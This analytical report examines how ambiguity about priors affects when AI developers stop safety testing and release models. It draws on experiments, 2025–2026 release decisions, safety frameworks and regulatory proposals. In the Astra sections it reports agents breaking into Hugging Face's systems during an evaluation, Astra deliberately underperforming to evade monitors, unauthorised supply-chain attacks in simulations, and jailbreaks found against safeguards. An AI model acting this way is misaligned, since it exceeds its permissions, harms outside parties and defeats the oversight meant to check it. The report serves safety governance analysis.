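*Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity* (Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort, 2013) measured how long people waited when they knew more or less about the odds. The 76 participants, all students at Tilburg University, each played 30 rounds. In each round, a project's value started at €9.80 and grew by about 3 percent a second. Participants could invest €10 at any moment and collect the project's value, but the opportunity could vanish first, with a chance of 5 percent a second in some rounds and 10 percent in others. One group knew that the two rates were equally likely, another knew only that the chance of the higher rate was between 20 and 80 percent, and a third knew nothing about that chance.

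Many opportunities vanished before participants acted, so Della Seta and colleagues estimated how long they would have waited. On average, the group that knew the odds invested when the project reached €13.61, and the group that knew nothing about the odds waited until €15.14. The group given a range of 20 to 80 percent (Δ = 2.8) invested at €13.83, which wasn't significantly different from the group that knew the odds.

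Della Seta and colleagues had expected ambiguity to make people invest sooner. Their model uses the maxmin rule and prior-by-prior updating, as Auster and colleagues' does, but investing pays a known amount. Only waiting is uncertain, so the worst case is always that the opportunity will probably vanish quickly, and the investor acts early. The longer waits in the experiment therefore count against the maxmin rule as a general description of behaviour. They do resemble the overlong testing that the rule predicts for capability tests, but a developer who releases a model faces uncertainty about the release itself.

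One explanation that Della Seta and colleagues offer is that people with only a vague prior may overreact to new evidence. In the experiment, overreacting makes people wait longer, because each second the opportunity survives is evidence that it will last. But in a capability test it would make a developer release the model sooner, because each month of testing that finds no danger is evidence that the model is safe.

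Another experiment found that ambiguity shortened the search. *An experimental test of a search model under ambiguity* (Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki, 2015) had participants search through offers worth different numbers of points. Those who behaved consistently across treatments accepted lower offers when they didn't know how the points were distributed. The 2011 version, *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Knightian Uncertainty*, also reports that the average search was shorter. Worst-case planning predicts this earlier stopping when accepting an offer brings a sure payoff.

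The experiments may disagree because they were set up differently. Asano and colleagues seem to have compared the same people with and without ambiguity, while Della Seta and colleagues showed each participant only one version. Della Seta and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were averse to ambiguity when they compared a clear bet with a vague one, but not when they saw only the vague one. If this explains the disagreement, a release committee that compares a novel model with a well-understood predecessor may be more averse to ambiguity than one that considers the new model alone.

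### Indecisive people and impulsive people

Auster and colleagues cite one study as evidence that the same people may both delay too long and decide too hastily. *The surprising relationship between indecisiveness and impulsivity* (Barkley-Levenson and Fox, 2016) compared people's scores on questionnaires about the two traits and found that more indecisive people tended to be more impulsive. They tended to act on urgent impulses and to give up on tasks, but were no more likely than others to seek thrills or act without forethought. However, people who hesitated because of high standards or perfectionism were less impulsive.

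Barkley-Levenson and Fox suggest that people delay or rush for the same reason, to avoid the unpleasantness of choosing. Auster and colleagues call this interpretation "uncannily close to our theory", but the resemblance is loose, because the tester in their theory stops early because of a calculation, not an urgent feeling. The questionnaires measured general habits, not responses to ambiguity, so the correlation would probably look the same even if their theory were wrong. The cautious staff who run capability tests may also resemble the perfectionists more than the impulsive group.

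### What a direct test would need to vary

A direct test could ask participants to accept or reject a series of boxes, some of them dangerous. Searching a box would cost money and might set off an alarm, but only if the box was dangerous. The experimenter would vary Δ by telling participants the exact share of dangerous boxes or only a range. Some participants would have to fix a stopping date in advance, while others could stop whenever they liked. With the running example's losses and detection rate, the model predicts these latest acceptance dates if no alarm sounds:

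| Share of dangerous boxes | Bound to a date | Free, without foresight | Free, with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 9.1% | 3.0 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Between 5% and 20% | 3.9 months | 3.9 months | 3.9 months |
| Between 1% and 50% | 4.1 months | 5.3 months | 5.3 months, with a 2.6% chance of earlier random acceptance |

An experiment could use minutes in place of months. The first two rows are useful controls, because binding participants to a date should not change their behaviour there. If it changed their behaviour in every row, ordinary errors or impatience would explain the result better than a shifting worst case.

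Foresight is the hardest condition to control. An experimenter could ask participants at the start of each round when they expect to stop, then show some of them how often they had stopped later than expected. Under the model, this should produce early acceptances only in the last row. The instructions also matter, because a fuller explanation, like the videos that Kuzmics and colleagues showed, might bring out behaviour that brief instructions would miss.

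The predicted 2.6 percent would be very hard to detect, because ordinary mistakes could easily hide it. In the earlier draft by Descamps and colleagues, participants named the urn their own evidence pointed against in about 4 percent of rounds. A better experiment would reverse the signal, so that searching could prove a box safe but not dangerous. The predicted chance of stopping early at random, now by rejecting the box, would be 46 percent.

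Participants would also have to lose money for rejecting a safe box but not for rejecting a dangerous one, because the payoff condition fails if every rejection pays the same. The experimenter would have to keep participants from learning the true share of dangerous boxes over many rounds, for example by changing the share each round and giving no feedback until the end. Even then, participants might not adopt the stated range as their own set of priors.

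### From students to a release committee

Even a clean result from such an experiment would be weak evidence about how a company decides on a release, because the stakes in these experiments were tiny. In the York experiment, watching the signal for the best length of time was worth between about 20 pence and £2 if that round counted, and only one round in 20 did. In the urn experiment, the two possible mistakes were equally bad and only the participant lost anything. A wrongly released AI model could harm millions of people who had no part in the decision.

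Larger stakes should make a release committee more careful than the students in the urn experiment, and it can hire analysts to do the calculations. But it gets far less practice. The students learned after every round whether they had been right, and they still hadn't fully corrected their mistakes after 80 rounds. A release committee makes a few such decisions a year and may never learn whether a model it withheld was safe.

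The ambiguity also has a different source. A student is uncertain because the experimenter has hidden a number, and the student has nobody to argue with. Committee members have reasons for their different priors and can try to persuade one another. On a committee, the "later self" who abandons the plan may be a different person who never agreed to it, such as a new head of safety.

A company could collect more relevant evidence from its own decisions by recording its planned release date every week, along with the reason for any change. If testing stays clean, a single-prior tester never moves the date, while a naive worst-case tester with the wide set postpones it during the early weeks. The company would need to record the reasons because a late laboratory or a broken test would also delay the release.

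## How developers stopped testing in 2025 and 2026

No AI developer appears to publish a weekly record of its planned release dates, so comparing real decisions with the theory means relying on announcements, system cards and news reports. In theory, a company that plans for the worst case across a disputed set of priors would keep testing after most of its own staff would have stopped, occasionally stop far too early, and choose testing times that depend only weakly on how likely danger is. Each of these patterns also has more ordinary causes, such as a rival's launch, a fixed deadline, or a comparison of the downsides of more testing with the harm it might prevent.

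### GPT-6 Astra, from August to December 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case. It began with an accident during a hacking evaluation, when other OpenAI models acting as agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents included the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated and never named. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

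On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It expanded its tests of the model's safeguards and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

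Eleven days later, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The large run restarted on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given any model that rating. It told reporters that the model was coming soon but declined to give a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Two days later it released Astra to the public, but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

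The strongest evidence for the rating came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

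An outside tester, the security company Irregular, got less clear-cut results. It set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved a challenge in the hardest category. Irregular worked without internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI chose the more worrying interpretation, although a sceptic could reasonably have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems.

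### What the delay was for

Astra's release came 27 days after the first announcement. A dispute about the prior probably explains only a small part of that delay, because the capability tests were fast. The browser attack took 41 hours. If exposing such a capability takes that long on average, single-prior testers at the two ends of the wide set, with a Δ of 4.6, would release 4.6 × 41 hours apart, or about eight days. A worst-case tester would test for only about four days longer than the midpoint tester. This estimate is rough, because it bases an average on one success, and experts also need time to set up a test and check its results.

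Work on safeguards explains more of it. Once Astra had produced working attacks, there was little doubt about its capability, and under the baseline model the company would have withheld Astra. But OpenAI could also release it with safeguards, so the company had to find out whether those safeguards would work.

Testing safeguards differs from testing capability because a developer can repair the weaknesses it finds. OpenAI's internal searches found new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The company fixed them and kept testing. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. One part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the models that did the attacking. After each repair, the company needs a new run of clean results, because the earlier ones came from different safeguards.

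Some of the 27 days involved no testing. In the week of the first announcement, OpenAI staff said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing down testing while it improved its security. In the baseline model, testing is harmless until release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Any damage a test can do belongs in the testing cost c, and a careful company may test more slowly because it fears the AI model.

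OpenAI said it stopped testing on 3 September because its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This fits a simple comparison of harms, in which the company stops when another week of testing would prevent less harm than the delay would cause. It would fit worst-case planning only if the most pessimistic defensible estimate of safeguard failure was also low enough, and OpenAI published no such estimate.

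OpenAI also admitted on release day, in its *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. A tester planning for the worst case would have had to give that finding a lot of weight. OpenAI weighed it against other tests, in which Astra broke security and safety rules less often than its predecessor.

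Competition is also a possible reason. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in the same month, but companies release models so often that the timing is weak evidence. OpenAI announced no deadline, though it may have had one internally. It corrected the system card on 9 and 22 September, which may reflect a rush to publish or just the errors common in long technical documents.

### Evidence that came after the release

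On 28 September, 25 days after release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other software relies on. The result matters for the release because OpenAI had cited Astra's better behaviour as a reason for confidence. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never had.

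The December result received more attention but matters less for judging the release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI had turned the safeguards off, so the result supports the Critical rating but is no evidence about the safeguards OpenAI relied on when it decided to release the model.

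Neither result proves that OpenAI stopped too early, because under any rule that allows releases, developers will sometimes miss something that a later test finds. A fair judgement would need OpenAI's estimate, on 3 September, of how likely another month of testing was to change its decision.

### "Cannot rule out" as a reason to act

Anthropic had used similar reasoning more than a year earlier. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security and usage controls meant for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had not determined whether the model was that capable. It said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models, and that it needed more study to reach a firm answer.

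A single-prior tester would often do the same, even though this sounds like planning for the worst. Suppose safeguards add a loss K whether or not the model is dangerous, and completely prevent a loss L if it is. A single-prior tester adopts them if p is greater than K/L, and a worst-case tester does so if the highest prior is greater than K/L.

With the wide set, the midpoint tester therefore adopts safeguards if the loss they cause is at most 9.1 percent of the harm they would prevent, and the worst-case tester adopts them if it is at most 50 percent. The two testers choose differently only when the loss is between those figures. Even the least worried colleague wants the safeguards if the loss is below 1 percent. In the running example, a month's delay causes a loss of 0.05, which is 0.5 percent of the harm from releasing a dangerous model, so everyone would accept a month's delay in return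 for fully effective safeguards.

Anthropic had prepared its new controls in advance, which made them easier to apply to Opus 4. A simple comparison of burdens and benefits therefore explains the decision at least as well as worst-case reasoning does. Competition is another possible explanation, because the company could release the model without finishing the study.

A precaution like this can shorten testing. Suppose safeguards prevent 90 percent of the harm from a dangerous model, so that H falls from 10 to 1 in the running example. The release threshold then rises from 0.5 to 5 percent, and a worst-case tester with the modest set releases after 1.6 clean months instead of 3.9. A company that already treats a model as dangerous also has less reason to find out whether it is.

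OpenAI did something similar with Astra's biological capabilities. It used four tests of whether the model could help a novice with laboratory work, each with a threshold based on experts' scores. Astra refused to answer many questions, so OpenAI also calculated scores that counted every refusal as correct.

| Test | Score as run | Counting refusals as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
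| Errors in published laboratory methods | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Knowledge that comes from hands-on work | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Counting refusals as correct is an example of worst-case reasoning, though it applies to a score and not a prior. It changes the result of only the third test, raising the number of tests above the threshold from two to three. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as "High", the level below Critical. It added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion, so it stopped testing without settling whether the model was dangerous in this sense.

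OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level for biology, which a model reaches if it can help experts make new threats or can carry out the whole process alone. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But the company said three of the four thresholds were difficult to set, and all three are provisional. A worst-case tester would have to ask whether Astra also fell below the lowest threshold that an informed person could defend.

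### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview's capability was hardly in dispute. Before Anthropic deployed the model, AISI gave it ten attempts at the institute's 32-step simulated attack, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, then released a safer version of Mythos in June. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

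The test had already shown the danger, so weighing the harms of a wide release against its benefits would be enough to explain the restriction, without worst-case planning over a disputed prior. Competition would normally favour a wide release, although a restricted one can also show customers what a company has built. A shortage of computing power would be another reason to limit access, and outsiders can't easily tell that motive from caution.

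The same test shows how much a result can depend on when the tester stops. If the model's true success rate was 30 percent, three attempts would have had a 34 percent chance of producing no successes. After publishing its pre-deployment results, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better. The first test had therefore measured a version that Anthropic was still improving.

In its November 2026 decision on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's higher biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

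That doubt is about the tests, not the prior for this model. If ability can jump without warning, clean results for one model are weak evidence about the next, so the next model's testers have to start again from a high prior. If each new model has a 2 percent chance of such a jump, the chance of at least one jump over six models is 11 percent, even if each decision looked sound when the company made it.

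Anthropic's decisions also differ in how much doubt justified a precaution. In May 2025, the company treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed the lower threshold because it was uncertain whether the model had. In September 2026, it still had some doubt about Claude Fable 5.1 but did not treat that model as if it had crossed the higher threshold. A company that took precautions whenever it could not rule out danger would have done so both times, but one that weighed the burden of the safeguards against the risk might do so only at the lower threshold, where the safeguards are probably less burdensome.

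OpenAI's decisions on biology follow the same pattern. On cybersecurity, however, it accepted heavy burdens as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. The accident at Hugging Face may explain the exception. OpenAI already had to rebuild its security, so treating Astra as Critical was less burdensome than it would otherwise have been.

Competition has influenced Anthropic's general policy, though nothing ties it to a particular release date. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. According to Axios, the company argued in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". A company that believes this has a reason to stop testing sooner when its rivals are close behind, no matter how much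 its staff's priors differ.

### Complaints that testing has become too short

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing.

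If a danger takes two months to find on average, a one-week test has about an 11 percent chance of finding it. The complaint is therefore serious if the tests have not improved.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

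Faster tests can justify a shorter search. If automation tripled λ in the running example, a tester with a 50 percent prior would stop after 2.1 clean months instead of 5.3, and would still be less likely to miss a dangerous model. But to justify cutting six months to one week, automation would have to raise λ more than 26-fold. It might achieve that for a question set or a simulated attack, but it could not for anything like the laboratory trial with novices.

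The Financial Times also reported complaints that OpenAI tested early versions of its models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were "basically identical". That may have been true of its models, but AISI's experience with Mythos Preview shows that a later version can do much better.

Outside testers have noticed the same time pressure. METR wrote in 2025 that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that the tests that best bring out a model's abilities are becoming longer and more expensive, while faster releases leave less time to run them.

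The shorter tests are probably not the early stops that Auster and colleagues predict. In their theory, an early stop is rare and random, and a company that avoids one tests for too long, but the reports describe a general move towards shorter testing. Competition, deadlines and better automation would all lead to such a move, whereas a dispute about the prior would do so only if it kept changing from model to model.

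The release schedule can also explain the third sign, testing times that hardly depend on the hazard. If a company launches a model every two months, it has to finish its tests within two months whether the model is probably harmless or probably dangerous. Its testing times would then vary even less with the hazard than the theory predicts for a company with modest disagreement.

### Records that would separate the explanations

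OpenAI's announcements between 7 August and 3 September give no probability that Astra was dangerous and no planned end date for its testing. Start and stop dates would help, especially if they separated testing from pauses for security work, but they wouldn't show whether the company planned for the worst case. A tester who plans for the worst case across priors from 5 to 20 percent stops on the same day as a tester with a single prior of 20 percent, so telling them apart would require knowing the company's internal range of probabilities.

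For a company with a set of priors as wide as 1 to 50 percent, a fuller record should show the following differences.

| Explanation | Planned release date while tests stay clean | Company's estimates at release |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning without commitment | Slips in the early weeks | The highest has just reached the release threshold |
| One averaged prior and a cost comparison | Stays the same | The average has just reached the release threshold |
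| Competition | Moves forward when a rival is about to launch | At no particular level |
| A deadline | Fixed before testing begins | At no particular level |

The company sets the averaged prior in the table at the start and then updates it. The company would also need to record what it thinks another month of testing costs, since nobody can calculate the release threshold without that figure. A stopping rule written before the first test would be even more useful, because the company would have to explain each departure from it at the time. The rule would have to cover safeguards as well as capability. For example, it could require a certain number of weeks without new problems after the last repair.

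Even complete records might not reveal random early releases. With the wide set, the sophisticated tester releases about 2.6 percent of safe models early, so a sample of 20 safe models would have a 59 percent chance of including no early releases. A 95 percent chance of including at least one would require about 114 safe models, all from companies whose staff disagreed that widely.

The public record also leaves out most of the models that companies decide not to release. A released model comes with a system card and outside tests, but a withheld one may leave almost no trace. OpenAI deactivated one unnamed model that outsiders know of only because it had helped to break into another company's systems. A study of released models alone will miss the cases in which a company gave up on testing and shelved the model. The theory predicts that premature stops will usually take this form when the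 possible harm is catastrophic.

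## Written commitments, limited release and outside rules

A stopping rule written before the first test is useful only if the company still follows it months later. With the wide set of priors, 1 to 50 percent, the best committed plan is to release the model after 4.1 months of clean tests. Overlong testing and random early release both happen because the company can change its plan along the way. Its own safety framework, an outside board, a regulator or a law could prevent some of those changes. Most existing AI rules of this kind cover what a company must do after it finds a danger, and hardly any cover when it must stop looking.

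### What the safety frameworks fix

In a safety framework, a developer describes how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to Wald's procedure. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. Scores that reach these thresholds suggest that a model may have a dangerous capability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert probing or a laboratory study.

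Wald's tester has the same three options but knows beforehand which results lead to each. OpenAI's committee relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and the framework doesn't limit how many deep dives the committee can request or how long they can take.

The clauses on what OpenAI must do after a finding are firmer. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it controls when the halt ends. In August 2026, eleven days after warning that its Astra model might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

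Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has no clause on when testing ends either. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but these are deadlines for reporting. Under the October 2024 version, a new round of tests had to begin after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this made its teams test often instead of thoroughly.

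That version also dropped prespecified evaluations, because Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. This is a good reason not to commit to a list of tests, but a weaker one not to commit to a date, since a company can promise to decide by a certain week using the best tests available then.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow the same pattern. The company sets alert thresholds on early-warning tests, draws up a response plan when a model reaches one, and makes release depend on a governance body accepting the argument that the model is safe enough. None of these steps determines how long the early-warning tests should last.

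*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A release threshold is the level of risk a company will tolerate. The single-prior tester in the running example stops at a 0.5 percent probability of danger. Without a comparable number from a company, outsiders can't tell whether it has tested for too long or too briefly.

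### Who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to release a model. They also propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The people most likely to want a different plan therefore can't change it alone.

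But revisions are frequent. Anthropic issued a new version on 24 February 2026 and revised it on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. A promise made in February to decide within 4.1 months would have had to stay in place through three of those revisions. Many of the changes were small, but the May revision redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The February version, in which Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, is the best evidence of how firmly such promises bind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member preferred the new, more flexible approach to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, whose crew tied him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Economists use this story to explain commitment, and the worst-case tester with the wide set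 has no way to commit itself.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place and added the Risk Reports. Both points are fair. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it was revised for, in which the company would pause alone while rivals go ahead, "has not yet arisen". A company that withdraws a central promise before having to keep it will have trouble convincing anyone, including its own staff, that it will keep to a testing date.

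The commitments in these frameworks also depend partly on what rivals do. Anthropic promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if the company is clearly in the lead, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It also promises a delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind warns that its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

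These clauses don't mention testing time, but their reasoning would shorten it. Suppose a rival's release means the developer's own model would add only a fifth as much harm. In the running example, H then falls from 10 to 2 and the release threshold rises from 0.5 to 2.5 percent, so a naive tester with the wide set would release after 3.7 clean months instead of 5.3. Anthropic's one check on this reasoning is that the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

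### How a clinical trial keeps to its rule

Medical researchers have long used preset stopping rules, in which they decide how strong the evidence must be each time they look at a trial's results. If they instead looked five times and stopped the first time the difference was significant at the 5 percent level, a useless drug would have about a 14 percent chance of appearing to work.

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial gave propranolol or a placebo to 3,837 people in the United States who had survived a heart attack. Its monitoring board planned to check the results seven times, with a standard for stopping that was very strict at first and close to the usual one by the end. At the second check, in October 1979, the difference in deaths was 2.24 standard errors. That would have been significant in a single test, but stopping then required 3.86, so the trial continued. At the sixth check,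 in October 1981, the difference was 2.82 and stopping required only 2.23, so the board recommended ending the trial nine months early. By then 7.2 percent of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8 percent of those on placebo.

An AI developer could copy several features of this arrangement. The board was independent of the people running the trial, the main outcome was fixed, and a high standard for stopping early made a hasty stop unlikely. The trial also had a last look planned for June 1982, after which it would end whatever it had found. A last look is especially important for a worst-case tester with the wide set.

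But a drug is not approved if its trial ends without finding a benefit, whereas an AI model is released if its capability tests end without finding a danger. An end date therefore protects patients from an unproven drug, but it would expose the public to a model that some of the company's staff still distrust. This is probably why no framework includes an end date. It would also look strange for a company to promise the public that it will stop looking for dangers on a certain day, when commercial pressure already pushes it to stop.

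### Restricted release as a third action

So far this report has assumed that the tester must either release the model to everyone or withhold it for good. Developers can also restrict a model to selected users, widen access in stages or add safeguards. Restricted access lets users benefit earlier, limits any harm and gives the developer a chance to withdraw the model.

Suppose that restricted access in the running example recovers half of the loss from delay, so that the loss is 0.025 a month instead of 0.05. If the model is dangerous, restricted use causes harm of 0.5 a month, a twentieth of the harm from full release, until the danger is discovered. Suppose also that the danger is discovered as quickly as in closed testing, and that withdrawing the model stops the harm.

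Restricted access is then better than closed testing when the expected harm, 0.5p, is less than the saving of 0.025, which means when p is below 5 percent. The rule for moving on to full release has the same form as before. Another month of restriction is worthwhile as long as λpH is greater than 0.025 + 0.5p, so the developer should release fully when p falls to

0.025/(10 − 0.5) = 0.26 percent.

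| Worst-case tester | Restricted access begins | Full release | Full release with only two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 1.6 months | 4.6 months | 3.9 months |
| 1% to 50%, bound to the first plan | 2.0 months | 5.0 months | 4.1 months |
| 1% to 50%, naive | 2.9 months | 5.9 months | 5.3 months |

The first users get the model much earlier, while everyone else waits longer because waiting now causes a smaller loss. With the wide set, the committed plan's worst-case loss falls from 0.21 to 0.18. The naive tester still tests for 0.9 months longer than planned, down from 1.2, so the third action reduces the commitment problem but doesn't solve it. How a sophisticated tester would behave is an open question, because Auster and colleagues consider only two final actions.

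The value of a restricted stage depends on whether withdrawing the model would stop the harm. Under its framework, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if its severe harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and in those cases withdrawal may come too late. If restricted use caused a harm of 5 a month, half the harm from full release, there would be no reason to have a restricted stage. It would be worth starting only once the probability that the model is dangerous had fallen to 0.5 percent, when the developer would be ready to release fully anyway. A hacking tool limited to vetted defenders is probably closer to the case where withdrawal stops the harm, while a model that could help one malicious user start a pandemic is closer to the case where it doesn't.

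The developer also has to learn something during the restricted stage. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm deciding whether to adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait. The pilot is better than waiting only if the expected value of what the firm learns exceeds the pilot's cost. A restricted release, unlike Tewari's pilot, can hurt outsiders, so a developer needs a stronger reason to run one. Vetted users may never attempt the misuse that the developer fears, in which case a month without incidents is much weaker evidence of safety than a month of testing that finds no problems. A developer that stops its own tests when restricted access begins could mistake the lack of incidents for proof of safety.

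Publishing the model's weights makes the release irreversible and lets outsiders remove the safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing the weights of an existing model can therefore require a new assessment, and testers should try modifying the model as an attacker would. A developer can still learn from restricted access first and publish later, but the evidence that justified restricted access may be far too weak to justify publication.

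### A cap on the speed of release

A regulator could also provide the commitment a company lacks. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what rule a regulator should set if it doesn't know what a firm will learn or want. The firm can scale up its technology but never scale it back. It learns by scaling up, which may cause harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but may give less weight to harms or more to gains.

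The regulator first works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it ran the firm itself with only its own information. It then caps the firm at that pace, a rule Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit. The firm may go slower without penalty but never faster, and the cap changes as the regulator learns.

No rule can guarantee the regulator more than it would get if it ran the firm itself, because the firm might know nothing extra. The speed limit guarantees at least that much. A firm that is at least as keen as the regulator to expand will hold back only if it has learned something worrying or expects to learn something useful by waiting, and in either case holding back is good for the regulator too. The full proof has to show this for every possible way of learning.

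Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee against both unknowns. They call a rule time-consistent if the regulator can never find a replacement that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. So a regulator that cannot bind itself would have no clear reason to abandon the limit.

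Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows what can go wrong without a hard limit. Under a simple tax on development, the worst case is a firm that sees no disaster and grows just optimistic enough at each stage to continue, even though a regulator with the same belief would stop. Tests that find no problems can make a firm more optimistic in this way.

In both papers the ambiguity concerns the firm, while the firm and the regulator share one prior about whether the technology is harmful. The 2024 paper cites forecasts of AI risk whose upper and lower quartiles differ by a factor of about 100, but only to suggest that learning about the danger may be difficult.

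A disputed prior would undermine the speed limit, because the regulator needs a prior to calculate it and would face the same dispute as the company. In the running example, a regulator with a prior of 1 percent would forbid release for 0.7 months, and one with a prior of 50 percent would forbid it for 5.3 months. A regulator that planned for the worst across that range, and updated each prior separately, would postpone the permitted date just as the naive tester postpones release.

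A temporary ban on release could still prevent early random releases. With the wide set, these happen only in the first 1.15 months, so a ban of that length would eliminate them. The sophisticated tester would then release after 5.3 months, as the naive tester does. The ban would not prevent overlong testing, because the firm could always release later.

### Promising both a level of risk and a date

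Some proposals would set developers both a maximum risk and a maximum delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the ceiling limits the risk of catastrophe in each month, and the deadline limits how late the developer may reach any level of capability, so that a rival can't catch up. The paper shows that nobody can guarantee both without knowing a lower bound on how productive safety research is.

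In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as risky as the ceiling allows if nobody had done any safety research. Reducing the risk to the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The deadline allows 30 months, with 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. The two promises are therefore incompatible if safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes.

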